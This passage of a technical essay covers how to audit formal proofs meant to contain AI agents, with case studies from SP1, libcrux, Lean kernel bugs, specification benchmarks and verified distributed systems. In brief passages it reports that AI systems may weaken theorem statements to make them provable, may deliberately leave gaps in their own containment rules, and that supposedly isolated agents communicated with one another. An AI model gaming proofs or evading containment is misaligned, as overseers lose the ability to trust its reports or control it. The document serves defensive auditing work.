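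The JALR theorem assumes that the sum is a multiple of 4, so it does not apply to this case. According to a comment in the file, this assumption could be proved with a newer version of SP1. But proving it would not have exposed the bug, which is that SP1 rejects some valid steps. The assumption is true of every row that SP1 accepts, because SP1's constraints reject any sum that is not a multiple of 4.

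Ordinary testing found the problem when SP1 failed two of 64 official compatibility tests, one for JALR and one for FENCE, an instruction it had never implemented. Compilers rarely produce the kind of jump that triggers the JALR bug. When one occurs, the program that makes the certificates crashes, which an attacker might use to disrupt a service. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

### Vacuous, wrong and missing theorems

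SLTI is an instruction that tests whether one number is smaller than another. One hypothesis of its theorem requires an entry in the row to be 0, and another requires the same entry to be 1. The first belongs to a similar instruction, SLTU, but a developer copied it into the file's section on SLTI, and Lean automatically added it to the theorem. No row satisfies both hypotheses, so the proof establishes nothing about SLTI, although Lean accepted it.

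SP1 had always handled SLTI correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove after the correction. But until then, a change to SP1 could have broken the instruction without making any proof fail.

Four of the six theorems in the files for loading data from memory had a different fault. Their specifications described loading one byte, but LH and its unsigned version, LHU, should load two bytes, and LW and LWU should load four. All six theorems were also unfinished.

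| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI: contradictory hypotheses |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | JALR: excludes valid inputs; LUI and AUIPC: no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six loads: unfinished, and four of these specify the wrong width; LD: no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

An axiom listing would have flagged the six unfinished load theorems, since each depends on a "sorry". It would have missed the other five problems, because LUI, AUIPC and LD had no theorems to list and the faults in SLTI and JALR were in the hypotheses. It would also have missed the wrong widths, which would have remained even if someone had completed the load proofs.

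Of the eleven instructions that fell short, only JALR had a known bug in SP1 itself. The proofs for the other ten provided less evidence than the announcement implied, but that is not evidence that SP1 handled them incorrectly.

### Using an AI agent to audit the theorems

Alex Hicks found the SLTI and load problems with an AI agent, after learning about the JALR bug. Hicks gave the agent that bug as an example and asked it to:

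1. list every declaration in the files, including theorems and lemmas;
2. write down the goal and assumptions of each one;
3. judge whether each goal and its assumptions were reasonable, given the RISC-V standard.

Gunton thinks that reading the lists of hypotheses by hand would not have caught these two kinds of error. That may be too pessimistic about the SLTI theorem, since its full statement shows the two conflicting conditions next to each other. But a person checking dozens of similar theorems could easily miss such a conflict, and an agent can ask the same questions about every one.

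The article does not measure how many errors such an agent misses or how many false alarms it raises. The task also suited an agent unusually well, because there was a detailed public standard to compare against. A policy for an AI agent's spending or file access has no such standard, so it is harder to judge whether the policy's goals are reasonable.

Gunton recommends that projects state a few overall theorems, because readers struggle to work out what many small ones establish together. The files should also record the exact version of everything they depend on. SP1's files recorded the version of Lean but not the version of SP1 that the constraints came from, so nobody could be sure which release the theorems described. Gunton also recommends rebuilding the proofs after every relevant code change and having both a new reviewer and an AI check the results before any public announcement.

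### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, and verified parts of it with F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these had caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging protocol. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

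Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, and Cryspen sells verified software. But many of the claims concern specific lines of public code, so other people can check them.

One of the four errors is a false lemma (a minor theorem used in proving larger ones), which states that any number with 12 binary digits, from 0 to 4095, fits in a single binary digit. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* explains why the error wasn't caught. The build system had a list of modules whose proofs were slow to check, and by default it accepted those proofs without checking them. No script or automated test in the project turned the checks on. The project's status page nevertheless listed the lemma's module as fully verified, while a comment in the source file described it as only partly checked.

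Another error was in the specification for ML-KEM, a method for exchanging secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step expands a compressed number x with d binary digits. The correct result is (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down. The specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1), so for x = 0 and d = 1 it gave 832 instead of 0. The specification also omitted a step from the encryption procedure.

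The running code was correct in both places. Symbolic Software writes that completed proofs would have shown that the code met the wrong definition. But the code and the specification gave different results, so a working verifier should have rejected any proof that they agreed. The errors survived because the build accepted that part of the proof without checking it, so steps 1 and 2 of an audit could have led an auditor to them.

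The fourth error was a contradiction between a function's definition and several axioms. The function, in the proof library, was supposed to multiply x by y, but its definition multiplied x by itself. The axioms described correct multiplication, for example that multiplying by 2 shifts the binary digits one place to the left. For 3 × 2, the definition gives 9 and the axioms give 6. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) concludes that every proof built on these axioms is unsound.

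That conclusion seems too strong. A setting hides the definition from the automatic solver, so the solver normally uses only the axioms. If the axioms are otherwise right, a proof that never uses the definition still holds for actual multiplication. A proof that uses both the definition and the axioms may establish nothing, so an auditor would have to check whether any proof does this. The simplest repair is to correct the definition and prove the axioms from it. The running code uses the processor's own multiplication instructions, so this error did not affect it either.

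### Cryspen's reply and what both sides accept

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users still have to trust the verification tools, the compilers, the system libraries and the rest of the code. Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

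Bhargavan's main evidence comes from HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F* code, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of supporting C code are unverified. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified supporting code, which is only about 1.3% as long as the generated code. This account comes from the developers themselves and lacks a full count of bugs, but it suggests that verification removed most errors from the code it covered.

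Cryspen and Kobeissi now agree on much of what was wrong with the running code:

- Cryspen's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults it fixes.
- The advisory for hpke-rs, in Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, credits Kobeissi with a third.
- RustSec (2026) rates another hpke-rs bug as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. A counter that must never repeat returned to 0 after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) operations.
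- GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* lists two faulty checks on digital signatures that Kobeissi had reported. Cryspen fixed both in March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

They still appear to disagree about whether the verified code had bugs, and the answer depends partly on what "verified code" means. If it means code that runs and has a checked proof, the four errors in specifications and proofs are not counterexamples to Bhargavan's statement. The errors do undermine the project's status page, which described unchecked proofs as complete. They are not vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because none of them gives an attacker anything to exploit in the running code.

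Two accounts of the build conflict more directly. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must pass verification before the developers merge any proposed change. Symbolic Software found that the automated tests never checked the slow modules. These statements cannot both be true of the same version, and an auditor could settle the question by reading the build settings and logs.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they rechecked the proofs automatically.

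*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) shows that someone could exploit such gaps deliberately. Kobeissi wrote five insecure pieces of cryptographic code that pass their tests and go through Cryspen's translation tool without warnings. Some of the gaps come from features that let a programmer add unproved facts, so an auditor should search for these features as well as for axioms, especially if an AI wrote both the code and the proof.

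### How far to trust the checker

The audit steps so far depend on the checker working correctly. None of the errors in SP1 or libcrux came from a faulty checker, but in 2026 people using AI found several faults in Lean's kernel. A checker is unsound if it accepts a proof of "False" (a contradiction).

On 22 July the maintainers of Lean (2026) fixed a soundness bug Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the maintainers recommend for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

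A more serious bug came to light three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when the kernel processed certain data types that contain other types, it built a simplified helper type and checked that instead. If the simplification removed part of the original definition, the kernel never checked that part, so an invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False.

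The release notes for Lean (2026) confirm that this bug worked even against comparator. An axiom listing would not have revealed the bug either, since the proof of False in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* uses no axioms. Lean's normal interface would have caught the invalid expression, so authors were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The attack required a program that sent definitions straight to the kernel.

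The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the relevant part of the definition, but the version in use had a bug, unrelated to Lean's, that let this expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

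In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which is about proof assistants in general, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the original kernel had missed. Systems that store complete proofs for rechecking also tend to put more features into the kernel, which creates more places for bugs, and the Collatz bug was in one of these features.

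De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. This seems right, but it also shows the limits of a second checker, since someone who can search both programs for bugs can build a false proof that exploits bugs in both. Checkers can also share bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its developer had adapted the affected code from Lean's kernel.

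Rechecking a proof has since become easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it also uses four other kernels. One of these, con-leche, can check all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. There is little reason to skip this step for a proof that people will rely on.

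Con-leche also has a proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. That proof assumes that the set theory in which it describes Lean's logic is consistent, and that the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly. Con-leche could also fail if the compiler or runtime had a bug. To reduce this risk, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

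Auditors of AI-written proofs should also keep control of the theorem's statement, because an AI that cannot prove a theorem might change the statement to something easier to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this in the Signal project, where the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

Dafny, which Moon and Varshney used for their agent framework, does not normally allow this kind of rechecking. It translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver, but does not produce a complete proof that a second kernel could check. An auditor can rerun the containment proof from source and inspect its assumptions, but still has to trust Dafny's translation and the solver.

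## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A proof can have no unfinished steps, use no unusual axioms and pass a reliable checker, and still establish the wrong property. The false step mentioned earlier, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51, is a small example. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, produced it by changing one number in a correct step, then gave both versions to Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a real number for the correct step but a natural number for the false one, which made the second theorem vacuous.

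Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for cases where a false claim is given a true formal translation. To measure it, they took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and had an AI model write a false version of each. Eight AI translators turned both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. The four translators trained specifically to translate into Lean often turned false steps into provable statements. On the three harder problem sets, Goedel, the best of the four on correct steps, did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The likely cause is training that rewards Lean code for being provable.

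Automatic repair can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that stopped the Lean statement from compiling, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The system revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the error.

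An auditor can use false claims in the same way to test an AI that writes specifications. For the spending gate, the auditor could ask it to formalize the claim that an agent with a limit of $100 a day cannot spend more than $150 in two days. If the checker accepts the result as a theorem, the translation has changed the meaning. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Cornish and colleagues point out, a translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

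### Testing the specification on known cases

The first test of a finished specification is to find a concrete case that satisfies all the hypotheses, as already described for proof files. Kimina's theorem fails this test, as the SLTI theorem in SP1 did. If x is allowed to be a real number, x ≈ 1.465 satisfies the hypotheses, but 3^(x+2) is then 45, which refutes the claim.

The next test uses examples of good and bad behaviour. The specification should accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. Suppose three developers each formalize the rule that the agent may spend at most $100 a day:

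- A: Every payment is at most $100.
- B: The day's payments add up to less than $100.
- C: The day's payments add up to at most $100.

| Payments in one day | Right answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and $40 | Accept | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
| $60 and $60 | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject | Reject |
| $150 and −$50 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept (wrong) |

B is too strong for a correct gate to satisfy, so the developers would notice the problem when the proof failed. A and C are so weak that a faulty gate could satisfy either without anyone noticing. The examples of bad behaviour therefore matter most for safety. Those for PocketFlow's rule about file reads should include the path "/work/../etc/passwd", which leads out of the workspace.

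*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turns such examples into small proofs. One example is a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order. Dafny fails to prove that the specification rejects [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500]. It then succeeds in proving that the specification accepts this output, which confirms the fault. The specification would even accept an empty list for every input. A correct one also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

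Tests of this kind don't need finished code. Goldweber and colleagues also wrote a program that flags specifications whose conditions ignore part of the input or output. They examined six published verified systems and found ten faults in their specifications, five of them with the help of these flags. In Amazon's verified encryption library, the specification allowed the main encryption function to return a single zero byte for any message. The code appeared to be correct, but a later update could have broken it without making the proof fail.

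Three of the ten faults were in assumptions about an attacker. QBFT is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. Its specification restricted the attacker too much by letting it copy certain signatures from only some types of message. It also gave the attacker too much power by letting it use honest computers' signatures without having received them. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the proof passed. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first error, the proof failed. A containment proof makes similar assumptions when it lists the actions available to the agent, so an auditor should also test that the model permits the attacks a real agent could attempt.

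### Mutation tests

Hand-picked examples cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Mutation testing makes many small changes automatically and reruns the proof after each one.

One version of this check changes the system and reruns the proof. Suppose a tool deletes the line of the spending gate that raises the counter, c, after a payment. The proof that c ≤ 100 still passes because c stays at 0, which shows that the theorem does not limit the money spent.

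Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this method for Dafny in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of change. They applied it to 794 programs, inspected 284 of the altered programs that still passed verification, and found five weak specifications. Most of the altered programs they inspected did not reveal a weak specification, partly because some changes to a program's text don't affect what it does.

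IronSpec's mutation method leaves the code alone and changes the specification:

1. Make one small change, such as replacing ≤ with <.
2. Discard the new specification if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, because the code is then certain to satisfy it.
3. Discard it if the change has made it vacuous.
4. Rerun the full proof. If it passes, the code satisfies a stricter specification than the one the developers wrote.

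A person then looks at the behaviour that the original specification allows and the stricter one forbids, and decides whether it should be allowed.

For example, suppose the gate's code has the correct limit of 100, but a developer mistypes the specification as c ≤ 1000. The proof passes, and it passes again when IronSpec changes the specification to c < 1000. The two specifications differ only when c is exactly 1000, so the developer has to consider whether an agent should ever be able to spend $1,000 in a day. With the correct specification, changing c ≤ 100 to c < 100 makes the proof fail, because the gate lets the counter reach 100.

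Goldweber and colleagues chose to change specifications because specifications are shorter than code and a solver can automatically compare the strength of two of them. Of the 61 changes that survived in their experiments, they classed 13 as false alarms. The method led them to a fault in the specification of a verified file server. The fault would have allowed two of the server's operations to return an error every time. The method can be slow. For the system with the longest proof, one run took more than three hours on a cluster of 21 servers.

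Neither kind of mutation reveals a mistake that the code and the specification share. If both wrongly set the gate's limit at $1,000, changing the specification to c < 1000 makes the proof fail, just as it would if that limit were correct.

### Writing the specification without seeing the code

To catch mistakes shared by the code and the specification, someone who has not seen the code can write the specification from the original requirement. If that person and the programmer understand the requirement differently, the proof should fail. Someone who reads the code first may just describe what it does, including its faults.

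AI models often write wrong specifications when given faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received a requirement along with an incorrect C program. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct, and every model's overall success rate was about a quarter. More capable models improved mainly in syntax and much less in faithfulness to the requirement. The experiment does not establish that the incorrect code caused the errors.

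Moon and Varshney built this separation, which they call an information barrier, into the AI pipeline that wrote PocketFlow's specifications. The AI model that derived the safety property was given only the framework's interface and a template for the property. A later step used this property and the code to build the rest of the specification, but could not weaken the property.

Each specification also had to pass three gates:

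- **Resolution:** Dafny can parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** The proof must fail when the pipeline empties its steps and reduces its main invariant to a formality. If it still passed, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- **Discrimination:** The proof must fail when an AI model inserts a plausible modelling error into it.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, on two agents, each with and without the barrier. Every specification passed all three gates, and Dafny completed every proof.

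For the agent that read files, the template worked well and the barrier made little difference. Without the barrier, the specification contained a few traces of the code, such as source lines quoted in comments, but it still constrained what the framework could do.

The other agent retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for them. With the barrier, the AI put them in a field intended for something else, so the safety rule for that field applied to them. Without the barrier, the AI recognised the mismatch and left the field empty. The safety condition was a rule about the items in that field, so it was vacuously true, but it still passed all three gates.

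The gates missed this because they change only the proof file and test a different part of the proof from the one containing the empty rule. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state, which extends the first test from the hypotheses to the conclusion. Changing the framework itself would probably expose the problem too, because a proof about an empty field would still pass if somebody removed the framework's permission check for retrieved documents.

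Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Also, if the same AI model writes both the property and the code, the barrier does not make them independent, because the model could misread the requirement the same way both times.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate textbook mathematics into Lean, without proving it. In the first version of the study, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages translated 400 graduate-level statements. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were rated faithful by both of the study's AI judges. In a later version with 227 statements, the figures were 87.2% and 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations in this version that compiled but failed the judges'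 test were wrong. So nearly a quarter of the 227 statements compiled with the wrong meaning.

Error messages helped the agent but also hid some of its mistakes. When they were its only tool, they raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127 and the number that compiled but failed the judges' test from 9 to 76.

These figures no longer describe the best models. Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of the statements from each. It rejected 54 of their compiling translations in total, but two newer AI models reviewed the rejections and found translation errors in only four. The reviewers attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2 and the rest mainly to defects in the textbook statements. This evidence is limited because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted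 translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

The result also illustrates how a judge's rejections become less reliable as bad translations become rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, and the share falls to 8%. As AI systems get better at writing specifications, an auditor who relies on the same judge will spend more time on false alarms.

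In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested the specifications that AI agents wrote for 581 programming contest problems. For each problem, the agent had to write two conditions in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The researchers then ran these conditions on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejected every invalid or wrong one.

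Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.1%. If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77%. It could usually solve a problem even when it wrote a wrong specification, producing a correct Python program for 153 of 187 such problems.

Agarwal and colleagues found three common faults in specifications: omitting assumptions about the input, rejecting correct outputs, and accepting wrong ones. Omitting an input assumption makes verification harder because the program has to handle inputs it will never receive. Accepting wrong outputs is more dangerous because a faulty program can pass verification. Newer models may do better, as they did in Lean. But contest problems are described precisely, whereas a rule for an AI agent may be a single vague sentence.

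*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on a task closer to everyday software, fixing real bugs and proving the fixes correct. In 81 of 500 attempts, all three judges rejected the result only because the specification was unfaithful. Unfaithful specifications were about ten times as common as unsound axioms. In one case, the program had to return the text "0-0-0" after one kind of error and a different text after another. The specification treated both errors as the same "fallback" and did not include the text, so a program that returned the wrong text would have satisfied it.

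### Who can judge intent

If one AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can misread the request in the same way in all three. The proof then passes, and mutation tests don't reveal the misreading. Asking the same AI to review its work helps only partly. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49, about a quarter. That figure alone does not show whether a different AI would have caught more.

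Containment adds a possible conflict of interest to the incentive to weaken statements that are hard to prove. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write PocketFlow's specifications, and an operator could connect the same models to the verified framework. If an AI writes the rules for its own containment, an auditor has to consider that it may have left a gap deliberately.

Human experts make mistakes too. One of the textbook statements in Zhang and colleagues' study is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis of the AI's translation but does not contain the identity, so the translated statement is false. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10,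 5 and 2 out of 10. Lahiri (2024) also found errors in human labels when evaluating a method for testing specifications.

Only the people who want a rule can decide what it should mean. An operator who cannot read Dafny can still say whether the agent should be able to make two payments of $60 in one day. It seems best for the operator to decide what should happen in a set of such cases before seeing the specification. An AI other than the one that wrote the specification can then look for more cases, especially ones where two reasonable readings of the rule give different answers.

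Some of these cases will show that the operator had not decided what the rule meant. For example, if the operator objects to the agent spending $200 in the two minutes around midnight, "a day" has to mean any 24-hour period, and the gate's midnight reset is wrong.

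## Checking the model against the deployed system

Even with the right specification, a proof can succeed for an unsafe deployed system if the model leaves out something the system does. The spending gate's model, for example, leaves out simultaneous requests. Including behaviour the system doesn't have does less harm. Like the cautious limits Ammann proposed for world models, it may make the proof harder to complete, but the proof still covers the real system.

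Checking conformance is therefore mostly a search for real behaviour that is missing from the model.

### Translation and refinement proofs

Developers can avoid many mistakes by generating the model from the code. A translator applies a fixed rule to each construct in the programming language, such as a loop or an assignment, based on a precise definition of its behavior. Tolmach and Klaus explain that one can prove a translator correct by proving each rule correct and then extending the result to whole programs by induction on their structure. Correcting an error in a rule repairs every model that depends on it.

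When an AI reads the code and writes a model of it, the model is the AI's interpretation of the code. It might omit what the program does after an error, and the proof would still pass. Correcting that omission does not prevent others.

A translator covers only the code it is given, so even if it described the gate's code exactly, somebody would still have to model the clock and the bank by hand.

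A translated model can also be too detailed to reason about, especially if many things happen at once. Developers then write a shorter abstract model and prove that the detailed one refines it, as Moon and Varshney did for PocketFlow. A refinement proof covers every possible run, which testing cannot do. But the detailed model still has to match the running program.

There can also be a gap between the upper description and what programmers rely on. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that seL4's code provably implements its abstract specification, but that nobody had proved that this specification implies what the reference manual tells programmers. An earlier project verified part of a library that runs on seL4 by assuming that the kernel's system calls behave as expected. One of these calls waits for a signal from another program, and its behaviour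 is harder to prove because anything may happen during the wait. Sison's group has almost finished the missing proofs for some of the calls.

### Running the model and the program side by side

If the model is executable, developers can use differential fuzzing, which runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Unlike a refinement proof, this tests the program that runs in deployment, along with its compiler and libraries. It can find differences but cannot show that there are none. For example, a fuzzer that sends the gate one request at a time would miss differences that appear only when two arrive together.

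Distributed systems, in which several computers exchange messages, are harder to replay. Developers can instead record what the real system does and check whether the model allows it. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a version of this method that cuts each recording into windows, each containing one action and the states before and after it. For the gate, one window might be "c was 60, the agent paid $40, c became 100". A checker tests each window separately, so a failure shows which action the model gets wrong.

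Checking windows separately can miss some faults, though. Suppose two requests for $40 reach the gate together when c is 60, and the program records the values of c it read and wrote for each request. Both windows show c going from 60 to 100, which the model allows. Only comparing the windows reveals the fault, because the second starts at 60 although the first ended at 100. An auditor should also check that each window starts at the value where the previous one ended.

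### AI-written models of Etcd and ZooKeeper

The same article reports results from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI models write formal models of eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. The leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and about 41% on a test of whether their formal models had the safety and progress properties expected of each system.

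Etcd, for example, is a data store that keeps copies of its data on several computers, which use a protocol called Raft to agree on the contents. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd's implementation of Raft, it produced something very like the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This specification passed the syntax check and ran without errors, but it captured little of the detail of Etcd. A proof about it would cover Raft, which has already been studied thoroughly, but not bugs specific to Etcd.

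The other example is ZooKeeper, a service in which servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. A model by Claude Sonnet contained two errors:

- **Old votes.** A real server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The model added new votes to a set without removing the old ones. If a server voted for A and then switched to B, the model counted a vote for each, so A could appear to have support that it had lost.
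- **Later rounds.** When a real server in round 1 of an election receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and processes the message. The model did not allow a server to process a message from a later round, although this happens in every election.

Both errors are omissions. The first adds a state to the model that the real system never enters, but it also leaves out the real state, which has only the new vote. A safety proof based on this model could miss faults that occur after a server changes its vote.

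Specula, an agent the SysMoBench researchers built later, has since beaten these scores and gets full marks for conformance on the current tasks. But full marks mean only that the model agrees with the recorded runs. In one test, the recorded runs never used a particular lock operation, so the method could not check it. The researchers also simplify the recorded states. For example, they sometimes replace a log with its length and the term number of its last entry, which could hide a mistake about an entry in the middle. An auditor should ask how many windows the developers tested for each action, as well as how many passed.

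### Where the bugs in three verified systems lay

The best evidence about which assumptions fail in practice comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it.

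| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out the same request twice could pass verification |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Its bugs came from mistaken assumptions about how these behave. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value.

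Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its state to disk. If the operating system temporarily failed to open the snapshot during a restart, the server treated the snapshot as missing. It could then answer requests as if none of the operations before the restart had happened.

One bug occurred in code generated from a verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list all the requests the first had missed and ran out of stack memory. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover memory use.

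The faults in the tools had a similar effect to the unchecked modules in libcrux. IronFleet came with incompatible files that made its prover crash. The build tool read only the first line of the output, which reported no errors, and missed the later line about the crash. The build tool would therefore have accepted any program, including one that asserted a contradiction.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults in the protocols and found none in more than eight months. In a one-year sample of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems suggests that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer.

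The study left out bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it cannot show that bugs in these parts of the trusted base are rare. The interfaces are still a sensible place for an auditor to start, because the faulty ones typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

### Testing the assumptions directly

Fonseca and colleagues turned their findings into a set of tests called PK. To test the shim layer, they replaced the verified code with small test programs that checked the properties it had relied on, such as messages arriving unaltered and the log surviving a restart. Another tool introduced faults into the environment by duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false error reports. PK also tested whether the verifier rejected proofs that ought to fail.

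PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but its developers designed it after finding these bugs, so this result is not an estimate of how many new bugs it would find.

The spending gate would benefit from the same kind of testing. A tester could replace the bank with a program that accepts a payment but reports an error, or could switch the gate off partway through a payment. The gate sends each payment before raising its counter. If it loses power between these two steps when c is 60, it may restart with c still at 60 even though the agent has spent $100. The proof doesn't cover this case because the model treats the two steps as one. Raising the counter first and saving it to disk would be safer, although a power cut could then use up part of the agent's budget without a payment.

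Testers can attack isolation in the same way, by putting two agents in environments that are meant to be separate and trying to pass a message between them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

### Enforcing an assumption about inputs

Some assumptions concern the inputs to a piece of code, and developers can make these true by adding a check. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026), a preprint on sandbox code, describes a program that reserves memory for n items of 16 bytes each. The program stores the total size as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 2³² − 1. If n is at most 2²⁸ − 1, the total is at most (2²⁸ − 1) × 16 = 2³² − 16, so it fits.

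If n is 2²⁸, the total is 2³², and the 32-bit result is 0. The program then reserves no usable space for 268 million items, so writing them overwrites other data. The proof excludes this case by assuming that n is at most 2²⁸ − 1, so it applies to the deployed system only if something enforces that limit.

The check has to come before the multiplication on every code path, and it has to test the same number that the rest of the program uses. Suppose n arrives as a 64-bit number and the program shortens it to 32 bits before checking. The value 2³² + 1 becomes 1 and passes. The program reserves 16 bytes but may try to write more than four billion items. A tester should therefore try 2²⁸ − 1, which the program should accept, and both 2²⁸ and 2³² + 1, which it should reject.

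Blain warns that the formulas in the preprint are reductions of the relevant arithmetic, not models of full programs. They may leave out a check elsewhere in the program that would prevent an overflow the solver finds. They may also leave out effects of the compiler.

### How Spectre broke an assumption about processors

Proofs about isolation usually describe a processor by its instructions and their effects on memory and registers (the processor's small internal stores). Real processors also run some instructions early. For code such as "if i is within the table, read entry i", the processor may predict that i is within the table and read the entry before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the result.

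*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that work that a processor discards leaves traces, although isolation proofs had treated it as if it had never happened. Data that the processor read by mistake can remain in the cache, a small and fast memory. If the discarded steps used a secret value to decide what to read next, an attacker can time later memory accesses to work out what is in the cache and infer the secret. The attacks affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, and undermined the assumptions behind containers and the separation of processes by operating systems.

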